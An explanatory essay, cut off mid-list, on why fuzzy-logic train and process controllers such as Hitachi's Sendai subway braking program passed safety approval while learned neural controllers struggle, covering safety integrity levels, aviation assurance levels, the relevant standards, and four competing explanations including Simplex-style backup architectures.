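# Why rule-based and fuzzy controllers passed safety approval and learned neural controllers struggle

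## How controllers work and what safety approval asks of them

A controller is a device or program that reads measurements from a machine or process and sends commands back to it. Thermostats, cruise controls and autopilots are controllers. Engineers build them from equations, written if-then rules, or neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on numerical weights fitted to data during training. Fuzzy controllers also use written if-then rules, but their conditions can be partly true, to a degree between 0 and 1. They have run cement kilns and trains for decades, most famously on the subway in Sendai, Japan. Neural controllers have flown on research aircraft, but authorities have rarely accepted one for a function that lives depend on.

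The difference in approval is hard to explain, partly because a fuzzy controller and a neural controller can compute exactly the same function. Approval also varies in scope, since an authority may have approved the controller itself or only the separate equipment that stops the machine when the controller goes wrong.

### Feedback: braking a train to a stop

Control means making some variable of a system conform to a desired value, a textbook definition that *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (Ladkin, 2024) repeats. For a train that has to stop at a mark on a platform, the variable is the place where the train comes to rest, and the desired value is the mark.

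The simplest way to stop a train at a station is to apply a fixed amount of brake at a fixed point and make no further adjustment. Engineers call this open-loop control, and it works badly on trains because their brakes are inconsistent. Yasunobu, Miyamoto and Ihara (2002), in *A Fuzzy Control for Train Automatic Stop Control*, describe a stopping controller they developed at Hitachi and first published in Japanese in 1983. They put the error in a train's actual deceleration at about ±30%, because pad friction, air pressure and the train's weight all vary. At full brake their model train should lose 5.14 km/h every second, but the real figure may be anywhere between 3.6 and 6.68. Ignoring the delay before the brake takes effect, the train stops from 36 km/h in 35 metres at the nominal deceleration, but it needs 50 metres at the lowest deceleration in that range and 27 at the highest.

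Feedback, or closed-loop control, deals with this by repeatedly measuring the result and correcting the command. On the Hitachi train, a generator on the wheels produces a pulse about every centimetre of travel, and a signal beside the track marks a known distance from the platform. Ten times a second, the program works out position and speed, predicts where the train will stop, and picks a brake notch (one of nine steps of braking force). If the brakes are weak, the predicted stopping point moves past the target and the program brakes harder, so nobody needs to know in advance how weak they are. The measurements are coarse. One centimetre in a tenth of a second is 0.36 km/h, so the program cannot detect a smaller change of speed between one reading and the next.

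The conventional way to turn an error into a command is PID control, short for proportional-integral-derivative. The command u is a weighted sum of three terms:

u = K₁·(error now) + K₂·(error added up over time) + K₃·(rate at which the error is changing)

An engineer chooses PID's three constants. Train builders used PID to make a train follow a target speed curve down to zero. In simulation, Yasunobu and colleagues found that their fuzzy controller changed the brake notch about half as often as PID and stopped within 10 centimetres of the mark. They concede that PID followed the speed curve better, but argue that following the curve is not what matters in driving a train. The simulation was the manufacturer's own, and it measured comfort and accuracy but not safety.

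### The same controller, written and trained

An if-then controller replaces the weighted sum with rules that a person writes down. Sandidzadeh and Shamszadeh's *Improvement of Automatic Train Operation Using Enhanced Predictive Fuzzy Control Method* gives examples of a driver's rules in plain words. The driver brakes with maximum force if the train goes over the speed limit, and keeps coasting if coasting is allowed. Anyone can read such rules. Their weakness is that the controller's output jumps at the threshold. Under the rule "add one notch if the predicted overshoot is more than 1 metre", an overshoot of 0.99 metres changes nothing, while one of 1.01 metres adds a whole notch.

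Fuzzy rules smooth out the jump. Lotfi Zadeh proposed the underlying theory in 1965, and in 1974 Ebrahim Mamdani applied it to a steam engine. A minimal version for the train has two rules, where e is the predicted overshoot in metres:

- If e is small, hold the brake (add 0 notches).
- If e is large, add 1 notch.

"Large" holds to degree 0 when e is 0, rises in a straight line to degree 1 at 2 metres, and stays at 1 beyond that. "Small" holds to whatever degree is left over. The controller averages the two commands, giving each the weight of its condition. At an overshoot of 0.5 metres, "large" holds to degree 0.25 and "small" to degree 0.75, so the output is 0.75 × 0 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.25 notch. (A brake that moves only in whole notches would need a rounding rule as well.)

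Now the neural version. A neural network consists of simple units, each of which adds up its weighted inputs and passes the sum through a fixed function. A common choice is ReLU, the "rectified linear unit", which leaves a positive number as it is and turns a negative number into 0. Two such units are enough here:

output = 0.5·ReLU(e) − 0.5·ReLU(e − 2)

At 0.5 metres the first term is 0.25 and the second is 0, because e − 2 is negative. Above 2 metres both units are active and the growth cancels out, because 0.5e − 0.5(e − 2) = 1.

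| Predicted overshoot e (m) | Fuzzy rules (notches) | Network (notches) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 − 0 = 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 |

The two formulas give the same result for every e of 0 or more, so a train would behave the same under either one, and no test could distinguish them.

The fuzzy and neural versions differ in where their numbers come from. In the fuzzy version, an engineer chose 2 metres, perhaps after asking drivers what they regard as a large overshoot, and could defend or change that choice. The neural network starts with arbitrary weights. The training procedure feeds in recorded approaches to stations, compares each output with what a good driver did, and shifts every weight slightly to reduce the difference, repeating this many thousands of times. Training might end with 0.497 where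 the engineer wrote 0.5, and 1.96 where the engineer wrote 2. The developers can justify the 1.96 only by saying that it fitted the recordings.

Working controllers are more elaborate than this pair. For each change of notch it could make, up to three notches either way, Hitachi's predicted the stopping point and scored the matching rule. It then carried out the rule with the highest score instead of averaging the rules. With a permitted error of 30 centimetres, as in Sandidzadeh and Shamszadeh's version, holding the brake scores 1 if the predicted stop falls within the tolerance, and 30 divided by the miss in centimetres if it falls outside. Changing the notch scores 30/(miss + 30), which reaches 1 only for a perfect stop. If holding would carry the train 60 centimetres past the mark, it scores 0.5. If one more notch would leave the train 10 centimetres short, that scores 0.75, so the controller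 makes the change, provided that enough time has passed since the last one for the passengers' comfort (1.5 seconds after a change of one notch). But if holding would miss by only 20 centimetres, it scores 1 and the brake stays where it is. Careful drivers do the same, leaving the brake alone when the stop is going to be good enough.

Neural controllers usually have far more than two units, and some continue to adjust their weights in operation. In the early 2000s NASA flew a modified F-15 fighter with a neural network in its flight controls. According to Ladkin, the network was meant to let the pilot keep flying normally after the loss of some control surfaces, and to improve certain manoeuvres. The research flights took place over thinly populated desert with a human pilot on board.

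### Control and protection

On an automated railway, the controller that stops a train at the platform may be separate from the one that prevents collisions. Automatic train operation accelerates, coasts and brakes for stations. Automatic train protection compares the train's speed with the speed permitted on the track ahead, and applies the emergency brake if the train exceeds it. Both are usually part of a larger system called automatic train control. A failure of train protection can cause a collision, whereas if train operation brakes slightly late, the train stops a metre past its mark with its doors in the wrong place.

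Sandidzadeh and Shamszadeh's train operation program includes the rule about braking with maximum force above the speed limit, and they give safety as its purpose. Even so, the program is a protection system only if the people responsible for the railway rely on that rule to keep the risk acceptable, and not if the emergency brake would act anyway.

Process plants also separate control from safety, and do so more sharply. Lundteigen (2026), in *Safety Instrumented Systems*, uses the example of pressure in a pipeline. The process control system keeps the pressure near its desired value in normal operation, but it may be unable to handle a sudden blockage downstream, or may itself have caused the upset. A second system, the safety instrumented system, therefore has its own pressure sensor and its own logic. When the pressure passes a preset limit, the logic switches off the signal to a valve,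 and the valve closes. Designers choose valves with a spring that shuts them when the power fails, so the plant is also left in a safe state if the safety system loses power. If this shutdown fails too, operators can trigger an emergency shutdown, which has its own separate logic. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Introduction*, describe these systems as layers of protection, with ordinary control as one of the inner layers, and assume that each layer is independent of the others. In practice the independence is sometimes partial. A plant may let two shutdown systems share a valve, as long as each has its own device for operating it.

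In a safety analysis, engineers start with the equipment and its ordinary control system and work out what could go wrong, including failures of that control system. They then add safety functions until the remaining risk is acceptable. A safety function is one that must work to keep the risk acceptable. The strictest requirements apply to these functions, whether the ordinary controller is simple, sophisticated or fuzzy, as long as its failure cannot disable them.

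On some machines, everyday control cannot be separated from safety. Railway signalling sets the green light and moves the points in normal operation, so a fault can be dangerous at once. Lundteigen notes that designers then have to treat the whole control system as a safety system. Aircraft are also difficult because they cannot be made safe by shutting down, as a refinery can. An aircraft in trouble has to keep flying until it reaches an airport, so something must keep controlling it.

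### Targets in numbers

Rail and the process industries grade how reliable a safety function must be by its safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026) describes the two scales used to set the level. A function that has to act less than once a year on average, such as an emergency shutdown, is graded by the probability that it fails when needed. If the function acts more often or continuously, the scale is the rate of dangerous failures per hour. The table also gives the equivalent reduction in risk, taken from a 61508 Association presentation, *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024).

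| SIL | Probability of failure when needed | Risk reduced by a factor of | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

A shutdown function with a failure probability of 0.005, for instance, falls within SIL 2. It may fail once in 200 demands, so if the pressure upset occurs once a year, the accident that the function guards against should follow about once in 200 years. Plants with several layers of protection mostly need only SIL 1 and 2. Railway signalling needs SIL 4 because no other system backs it up.

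In aviation, safety requirements depend on the consequences of a failure. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), sorts failures of large aircraft by severity and sets a maximum probability per flight hour for each class. More severe effects also require a higher development assurance level (DAL), which sets how rigorously the manufacturer must develop the system.

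| Worst effect of a failure | Target per flight hour | DAL |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ or less | A |
| Hazardous: serious or fatal injury to a few people, or a crew that can no longer cope reliably | 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
| Major: significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
| Minor: slight loss of safety margin | 10⁻³ or less | D |
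| No safety effect | none | E |

The figure of 10⁻⁹ comes from dividing an overall safety target among failure conditions. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the target is fewer than one accident caused by aircraft systems in 10 million hours, and a typical large aircraft has perhaps 100 failure conditions that could cause one, so each is allowed a hundredth of that rate. The FAA also requires that no single failure lead to a catastrophe, however small the calculated probability.

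No one can confirm such a target by watching a system run, since a billion hours is about 114,000 years. For hardware, engineers calculate the probability from the failure rates of parts. Software has no parts that wear out and fails because somebody specified, designed or coded it wrongly, so every copy contains the mistake from the first day. Lundteigen points out that the failure probabilities do not capture all failures of this kind, which is why a SIL also sets how much care the developers must take. IEC 61508, the general standard behind the SILs, contains tables of techniques, each marked mandatory, highly recommended, recommended or not recommended at a given SIL. A developer who omits a highly recommended technique, or uses one that is not recommended, has to justify the choice.

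The FAA similarly reasons that exhaustive testing and direct inspection can show that a simple system is correct. When a system is so complex that it would need too many tests, or nobody could list all the states to test, the manufacturer may use development assurance instead. This is planned, systematic work to find and correct errors in the requirements, design and implementation. Both approaches assume there are written requirements to check the program against.

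### The standards and the people who sign

Four standards recur in the three industries.

- EN 50716, published in 2023, sets the requirements for railway software in Europe; the catalogue entry from the Estonian standards body EVS (2023) shows that it covers both signalling and on-board software, which previously had a standard each.
- DO-178C is the guidance for developing airborne software, and the FAA accepts it as one way of showing compliance.
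- IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic and programmable safety systems, used chiefly by equipment manufacturers, and in Lundteigen's reading its current edition, from 2010, does not permit artificial intelligence.
- IEC 61511 applies the same ideas to process plants and addresses the companies that design and run them.

IEC 61508 grew out of an earlier dispute over a new technology. Until the 1980s, safety systems used electromechanical relays. When programmable controllers arrived, many engineers doubted that anyone should trust them with safety, because their logic was less transparent than wiring, their faults could stay hidden for years, and they were too easy to change. Industry spent much of the 1990s working out how to use software safely, and the first edition of the standard followed in 1998.

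Following a standard is different from having permission to operate. Certification is a formal finding, by an authority or an accredited assessor, that something meets stated requirements. "Approval" is broader and can mean any permission to operate, even a manager's signature.

Aviation authorities such as the FAA and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certify aircraft designs themselves by issuing type certificates. Software does not get its own type certificate; the authority accepts it as part of the aircraft or equipment that contains it. The FAA's guidance is not binding, so a manufacturer may propose another method of showing compliance, but it must persuade the agency that the method is adequate.

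In European rail, an independent assessor examines the evidence that the software meets the standard, and the EU Agency for Railways or a national safety authority then authorises the vehicle. The EU directive on rail interoperability links the standard to the law, and Genorma's catalogue entry *EN 50716:2023* (2023) lists it as related legislation. *AI and Functional safety* (Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig, 2024) explains that once the EU formally recognises a standard as "harmonised", manufacturers can use it to demonstrate that they comply with the law behind it.

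In the process industries, private companies such as TÜV and exida issue most of the certificates. They certify that a sensor, valve or safety controller is fit for use up to a given SIL. The certificate comes with conditions. For one ABB safety controller, engineers may write programs as function block diagrams up to SIL 3, but as sequential charts only up to SIL 2. Field experience can also count as evidence, but exida has suggested a threshold of 30 million operating hours across at least ten applications, and a software upgrade can invalidate the record.

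Certificates for individual parts do not cover the whole plant, so IEC 61511 also requires a functional safety assessment before start-up. Independent reviewers spot-check the main documents and question the people involved, often over a day or two. The plant's owner stays responsible throughout, and a public regulator may intervene. Ladkin (2008) notes that Britain's Health and Safety Executive uses IEC 61508 to judge whether a company has reduced risk as far as the law requires. All of this scrutiny is directed at the safety functions, so a fuzzy controller that runs a kiln within limits enforced by a separate safety system may not need a certificate.

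## Four explanations of the difference and what each would allow

Separate safety systems, like the one on the kiln, could be the main reason fuzzy controllers won approval, but there are three other possible explanations. People can read fuzzy rules but not the weights of a large network. Fuzzy controllers mostly had small, clearly defined tasks. And standards committees wrote their requirements for conventional software, before anyone knew how to check a trained network.

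A typical fuzzy controller had readable rules, few inputs, conventional code and an emergency system behind it, so studying fuzzy controllers alone cannot show which of these features explains why they passed safety approval. The answer affects policy because each explanation implies a different rule about where a neural controller may be used.

### Readability

The readability explanation is that authorities trusted fuzzy controllers because reviewers could understand their rules. A reviewer who reads "if the overshoot is large, add one notch" can compare the rule with the written requirement and work out what the train will do in situations nobody tested. A reviewer can't compare any single weight in a large network with a requirement in this way. If this explanation is right, learned components should stay out of safety functions.

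The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case against unreadable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). Her main examples come from criminal justice and medicine, not machinery. She calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to understand or if its owner keeps it secret. Developers often add a second model to explain the first. Rudin objects that the explanation cannot be completely faithful, because if it were, developers could use it instead of the black box. If the two models agree 90% of the time, 10% of the explanations are wrong.

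Readable models also make it easier to find mistakes. One neural network for X-ray images had learned to use the word "portable" in the image, which described the X-ray machine and not the patient. Rudin argues that nobody could have missed this mistake in a readable model.

The usual reply is that readable models are less accurate. Rudin calls this a myth, at least for data made up of meaningful measurements. When Rudin's team predicted failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1%, and the team gained more by reading the results and correcting the data. Another comparison involves COMPAS, a commercial risk score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. It takes more than 130 factors. An algorithm called CORELS produced three if-then rules based on age, sex and past offences, and they predicted new arrests in a Florida county about as well. CORELS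 looks for the list of rules that minimises

(fraction of training cases it gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules)

With λ set at 0.01, an extra rule has to get at least 1% more of the cases right to earn its place.

These rules came from data, so Rudin's argument doesn't support a ban on learned components. COMPAS was designed by human experts and is a black box only because its owner keeps it secret. Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should be allowed to deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require companies that introduce black boxes to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are.

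Applied to controllers, Rudin's policy would allow a fuzzy controller whose numbers came from training. It would also allow the two-unit braking network, which anyone can work through by hand. But it might exclude a fuzzy controller with several hundred interacting rules, since Rudin says a person can keep about seven things in mind.

Ladkin argues that standard verification methods mostly work on symbolic AI, meaning programs that reason with explicit symbols and rules. The techniques in IEC 61508, however, do not cover software whose inner workings nobody can analyse. Statistical testing could in theory fill the gap, though its use for safety software is controversial. Ladkin nevertheless considers automated vision too useful to exclude, and sees the challenge as enclosing the network safely within a larger system and learning more from its structure and training history.

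A ban on learned components in all safety functions therefore goes further than either Rudin or Ladkin. Lundteigen reads IEC 61508 as coming close to such a ban. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) proposes a narrower restriction for a monitor that includes a learned sensor. It calls it "a reasonable design choice" to keep machine learning out of the guards, the parts that detect when the system is leaving its permitted limits. The guards need a higher degree of assurance than the sensor, and learning could make their behaviour impossible to verify.

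### Placement

The placement explanation is that authorities could accept fuzzy controllers because something else kept the system safe. If this is right, a neural controller could be used in the same position, whether or not anyone understands it.

The theory behind this comes from the computer scientist Lui Sha, whose 2001 article *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* questions the common belief that software becomes more robust when several teams write different versions of it. Lecture slides from the University of Illinois express the relationship as

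R = e^(−kCt/E)

where R is the probability that a program runs for time t without failing, C is its complexity, E is the effort spent on it and k is a constant.

Suppose kCt equals 1 and a team has 10 units of effort. A single program that gets all 10 units works with probability e^(−0.1), or about 0.90. If the team splits the effort equally among three versions and takes a majority vote, each version works with probability 0.74, and the vote is right with probability 0.83 even if the versions fail independently. The team would do better to spend 8 units on the main program and 2 on a backup that is a tenth as complex, which work with probabilities 0.88 and 0.95. If they fail independently and the switch between them is perfect, at least one works with probability 0.994.

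The backup can be simple because it only has to keep people safe. In a car with power steering, the driver must still be able to steer when the power fails, and a mechanical linkage is enough for that. The power assist makes the wheel easier to turn, which is a matter of performance. Sha's Simplex design applies this to software by switching to a simple, verified controller when the complex one puts the system in danger. Crenshaw (2008) writes in *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, a dissertation Sha supervised, that the system "retains the safety of the first while gaining the features of the second".

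This argument holds whether engineers wrote the complex controller or trained it. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) applies the design to deep-learning components. *Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine* (2024) extends it to a controller that keeps learning during operation, with the aim of guaranteeing safety even if the learning fails.

Sha was writing about complex software in general. The historical claim about fuzzy controllers applies Sha's principle, and it needs its own evidence of what each approved controller did and what safeguards backed it up.

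*AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) makes the strongest current case for the policy. It distinguishes "safe AI", in which engineers try to make the model itself trustworthy, from "safe use of AI", in which they treat the model as an untrusted black box and check it from outside. Bloomfield and Rushby want governments to require or encourage external monitoring, fail-safe mechanisms and partitioning (barriers that stop a fault in one part from spreading), especially in high-risk applications. Assessors would then spend most of their effort on the monitor, the backup and the independence of both from the network.

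It is hard to find a guard that does not itself depend on learning. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that perception is hard to provide without AI, so a guard for a vision system may have to use AI as well. They also hold, in *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (2024), that nobody can assure the accuracy of a learned perception system. Even when a guard works, tight limits can make the learned component less useful, as *Safety Case Templates* notes. A guard also needs a safe action to switch to. The model cars in Crenshaw's laboratory could stop when the system's confidence in their positions fell too low, but an aircraft in flight cannot.

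### Task

Hitachi's braking controller worked from a train's speed and position. For any combination of the two, an engineer could calculate whether a brake command would stop the train close enough to the mark. But nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels in a camera image count as a person on the track, so developers train a network to recognize one. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) names perception in poor visibility as a problem that conventional engineering cannot readily solve. The difference in approval may therefore come from the tasks and have little to do with whether a controller uses rules or learned weights.

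Ladkin defines exact terms for this idea, though not to explain how fuzzy controllers won approval. Ladkin calls a subject precise to the extent that questions about it have definite answers in the real world, and vague otherwise. "Will the train stop within 30 centimetres of the mark?" is a precise question, and "Is this medical scan normal?" is a vague one. A network's answers to vague questions can still be accurate, but people can judge their accuracy only by experience and by comparison with experts. Fuzzy control is precise in this sense despite its name, because the engineer defines "large" with an exact formula applied to a measured distance.

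An example of the problem is the March 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an experimental Uber car killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across the road. According to Ladkin, the car's sensors had detected her, but the software kept changing its classification of her during the last five seconds before the crash. The crash also supports the placement explanation, because Volvo had fitted the car with its own automatic braking system and Uber's system had replaced it.

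Under this explanation, permission would depend on the task. A network could run a process with a few measured inputs and a complete specification, while vision would face much stricter limits whatever the technology. The FAA accepts the general principle in its framework for aircraft automation, where approval criteria differ by type of task. But its example types are control, such as an autopilot, and information, such as a fuel calculation, rather than tasks that people can specify and tasks that they cannot.

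One approval effort fits the task explanation well. Collins Aerospace built a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, replacing a conventional algorithm that needs much more computation. Since that algorithm already existed, someone had been able to specify the task. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA and Collins agreed on how to show that the network complies with the rules. But the function is only level D and the pilot makes the decision, so low stakes could explain the agreement equally well.

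A controller with few inputs can still be hard to specify. NASA's F-15 network dealt with physical quantities such as the aircraft's motion, but an aircraft can be damaged in countless ways.

### Missing methods

Bezzecchi and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to missing methods. Aviation standards call for engineers to link each written requirement to the code that meets it, but nobody can link a particular weight in a neural network to a particular requirement. Structural coverage, which measures how much of a program the tests have exercised, also loses its value. Every neuron takes part in every calculation, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage.

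A single test of the two-unit braking network at an overshoot of 0.5 metres runs all of its code but doesn't show how it would behave at 3 metres. The same could be true of a fuzzy controller that calculates and averages all its rules every time.

Bezzecchi and colleagues conclude that traditional methods are not enough on their own, though they do not regard networks as random or unpredictable. EASA (2026) takes a similar position in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities. Engineers may be unable to describe a learned system's behaviour fully by breaking requirements down into smaller ones, so EASA asks for additional evidence without lowering its safety expectations. A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) is writing a new standard for the same reason.

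The two main candidates for the additional evidence are learning assurance, which covers the data, training and tests behind a model, and formal verification, in which researchers prove mathematically that a trained network has a stated property for every input in a given range. NASA has listed the evidence it considers relevant for networks that stop learning before they enter service, and has made preliminary suggestions for a certification process.

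IEC 61508 is a precedent, since it came out of a similar dispute over programmable controllers. The analogy is limited because people wrote those controllers' programs line by line, so the new methods could start from readable text.

Under this view, regulators would open functions to networks in steps as the evidence improves. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will at first accept no learned components at levels A and B, and will revisit the limit as techniques develop. The SAE and EUROCAE committee had not agreed on guidance for those levels either. Holders of this view therefore do not promise that networks will ever qualify for the most critical functions, and think that it depends on the evidence.

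Some people in the industry doubt that much is missing from existing assurance methods. Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future* quotes Ford, a speaker who described the Collins project, as saying, "I don't think we need to reinvent assurance." Ford would verify a function by its behaviour and its effect on safety, whatever technology it uses. The FAA also prefers existing processes except where they are clearly inadequate, and it is concerned that the draft standard concentrates on how developers build a network, with too little on the finished product.

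Rudin's objection to explanations also applies to heat maps, which are among the techniques that developers may use to meet EASA's demand for explainability. A heat map shows which parts of an image most affect a network's answer, but not how the network uses them. In Rudin's example, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same.

### Where the policies and the facts diverge

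The table applies the four policies to some hypothetical uses of a neural network. The readability column uses the strict version, which keeps learned components out of all safety functions.

| Use of the network | Readability | Placement | Task | Missing methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs a kiln that has a separate shutdown system | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Decides from pressure readings when to close a pipeline's safety valve | No | Only with a simple backup | Yes, if it meets a complete specification | Yes, once the evidence matches the SIL |
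| Looks for people on the track and applies a train's brake | No | Only if another system catches its misses | No, or only in narrow conditions | Not yet |

Rudin's own policy would lead to different answers. It would probably rule out the network for the pipeline valve, where a few written rules should work as well, but it could allow a network to detect people on the track if no readable model did so equally well.

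The small number of approved neural controllers is weak evidence for any of the explanations, because a company that expects a refusal may never apply. Cases in which the usual features of a fuzzy controller come apart are more informative, and they bear on these questions:

- Did assessors read the rules of the fuzzy controllers they approved, and did reading them reveal dangerous faults? It would count against readability if they had approved a fuzzy controller for a safety function on test results alone, or if they refused a short, learned list of rules that anyone could follow.
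- Did any approved fuzzy controller perform a safety function itself? If one did so with nothing behind it, placement cannot be the whole explanation. Placement would also suffer if authorities refused neural controllers that had effective, independent protection.
- Do authorities treat rules and networks differently when the task is the same? The task explanation fails if they accept the rules and refuse a network with the same inputs and the same specification. Aircraft collision avoidance comes close to such a test, because engineers have built it in both ways.
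- How much can proofs and learning assurance establish, and is it enough for the most critical functions? Missing methods would be a poor explanation if an authority approved a network for a critical function with the old methods alone, or refused one whose developers had proved that it met its whole specification. It would also lose force if tracing and coverage turned out to reveal little about fuzzy rules, since the old methods would then not have justified those approvals in the first place.

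## What safety role approved fuzzy controllers had

The usual example of a fuzzy controller trusted with people's lives is the program that drove trains between stations on the subway in Sendai, a city in northern Japan. The subway opened on 15 July 1987 with 16 stations on 13.6 kilometres of line, and soon carried about 200,000 passengers a day. If the placement explanation is right, something other than the fuzzy program must have kept those passengers safe.

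### How the program drove

Hitachi's 1983 design scored each possible brake command on stopping accuracy, comfort and running time. The accuracy scores depend on where the train would stop. The comfort score depends on how recently the program moved the brake and by how many notches. It is 0 for the first second after a change, then rises in a straight line, reaching 1 after 1.5 seconds if the change was one notch and after 2.5 seconds if it was three. The running-time score depends on whether the train has reached the point where it should start braking for the station, because braking earlier would lengthen the journey.

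Each rule's score is the lowest score among its conditions. In the earlier example, holding the brake scored 0.5 for accuracy and adding one notch scored 0.75. If the program last moved the brake by one notch 1.2 seconds ago, the comfort score is 0.4, so the rule for adding a notch also scores 0.4 and the program holds the brake. At 1.4 seconds, the comfort score is 0.8. If the predictions haven't changed, the rule for adding a notch now scores 0.75 and the program adds the notch.

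The program also updated its estimate of braking performance. Once a notch had stayed unchanged for about two seconds, it calculated the real deceleration from the distance travelled in each interval and used the result in its next predictions.

Yasunobu and colleagues simulated a 129-tonne train on level track and on slopes of 0.5% in both directions, with brakes up to 30% off their nominal strength. Their fuzzy controller stopped the train within about 10 centimetres of the target, with half as many notch changes as a PID controller.

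A later simulation covered a whole line. It appears in *鉄道車両用制御エレクトロニクスの動向* (大村, 秋山 and 小野関, 1986), a Hitachi survey of train electronics. The survey calls the line only the subway of "S City", but the line's 17 stations and 14.83 kilometres match Sendai's line with the extension that opened in 1992. The railway calls the two directions "up" and "down".

| | Up, fuzzy | Up, PID | Down, fuzzy | Down, PID |
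|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest stopping error (cm) | 10.5 | 33.5 | 25.4 | 34.4 |
| Standard deviation of the error (cm) | 5.4 | 11.6 | 7.1 | 10.7 |
| Energy used (kWh) | 95.0 | 97.3 | 91.2 | 94.3 |

The fuzzy controller did better in both directions, but it stayed within roughly 10 centimetres in only one. It used 2 to 3% less energy.

The later simulation did not measure safety either. After the line opened, engineers from the city's transport bureau and Hitachi described the whole system in *仙台市地下鉄の鉄道トータルシステム* (佐藤, 大島 and colleagues, 1988). They list the improvements from fuzzy control as a more comfortable ride, more accurate stops and lower energy use. They add that automatic driving reduces the crew's workload, evens out differences between drivers and leaves the driver calmer when something goes wrong.

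### The equipment behind the program

The same article says that the fuzzy controller drove the train with automatic train control (ATC) as its backup. In Japan, ATC usually means the protection system itself. Watanabe, who worked on its digital successor, explains that in the older kind, equipment on the ground calculates a permitted speed from the distance to the train ahead and the condition of the line, and sends it to the train continuously.

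Hitachi put the fuzzy controller in the left half of a cabinet and ATC in the right half. 大村 and colleagues describe the chip at the centre of the ATC half. The chip compares the speed measured at the wheels with the permitted speed and operates a relay that commands braking. It also detects faults in its own circuits, a broken wire to the speed sensor, and a train rolling backwards. The designers chose a type of circuit that already had a good reputation for failing safely, and laid it out carefully so that it would keep this property when shrunk onto a chip. 大村 and colleagues make no comparable claim for the fuzzy controller.

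The fuzzy program took some account of safety. Togai (1990), a set of workshop slides from the fuzzy-logic company Togai InfraLogic, reproduces a diagram of the program that includes a safety score, which depends on the time left before the train reaches a lower speed limit. A good driver also slows down in time for the next limit, and a program that didn't would keep setting off the ATC brake. But the railway did not have to rely on this score to prevent a collision.

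Mizuma's *Measures for Ensuring the Safety and Security of Automated Operation* states the general principle for Japanese railways that ATC brakes the train to a stop even if automatic driving goes out of control. ATC typically has to meet SIL 4, Mizuma reports, while SIL 2 is often enough for automatic driving. These grades cannot have applied to Sendai's original approval, because the first edition of IEC 61508 came out 11 years after the line opened.

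The placement explanation would be weaker for systems that run automatic driving and ATC on the same computer. Mizuma says Japanese operators often do this, and therefore aim for SIL 4 in both. On a shared computer, a fault in the driving program could affect the protection, so developers could not treat the driving program as an untrusted component. In Sendai, driving and ATC had separate electronics. The fuzzy controller used one microprocessor for driving and another for data and announcements, and either could keep working if the other failed.

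ATC does not protect passengers from every hazard. Sendai's trains also had a driver on board, so Mizuma classes the line as semi-automated. Engineers for the subway in Fukuoka, which became Japan's first driverless subway in 2005, listed the hazards and who or what deals with each. Some entries show how much a semi-automated line leaves to the driver.

| Hazard | Semi-automated line | Driverless line with an attendant |
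|---|---|---|
| Collision with another train | ATC | ATC |
| Stopping in the wrong place | Driver | Automatic system |
| Derailment | Driver | Automatic system |
| Passenger caught in the doors | Driver | Automatic system |
| Person fallen onto the track | Driver | Automatic system |
| Fire on the train | Driver | Attendant |

On the semi-automated line, the driving program is not responsible for preventing any of these hazards, including the one it is most likely to cause, a stop in the wrong place. If Sendai's program had failed to brake for a station, ATC would have kept the train within the permitted speed and away from the train ahead, but if the line ahead was clear, it might have let the train run past the platform. The driver would have had to brake. If the train had stopped with some of its doors beyond the platform, the driver could have left them shut, because the driver controls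 the doors on such lines.

To help drivers with this work, Sendai filmed each platform and sent the picture by infrared beam to a screen in the cab until the last carriage had left the station. Both the screen and the automatic driving were valuable because the city wanted to run each train with one crew member.

### Who gave permission

The Japanese government licensed Sendai's railway before anyone had published a design for the fuzzy controller. The city received the licence on 30 May 1980, according to the Sendai City Transportation Bureau's chronology, *沿革*. The oldest paper on fuzzy train driving that Yasunobu and colleagues cite is their own, from 1981.

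Sendai City Transportation Bureau's *新たな交通インフラ整備* (2026), a chapter of its official history, describes difficult talks with central government before the licence. Afterwards, officials travelled to the ministries in Tokyo once or twice a month to make sure the project complied with the Local Railway Act. The chapter does not record whether the fuzzy program was discussed at these meetings. It names the Ministry of Transport as the authority that approved the later extension. Sendai's second line also needed permission as a railway. According to the Japan Subway Association's *Sendai Municipal Subway*, the city obtained authorisation to operate it in 2003 and approval to build it in 2005, ten years before it opened.

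The testing before the opening took more than two years:

- In March 1985 the first prototype train arrived, and engineers began running it on the tracks of the depot.
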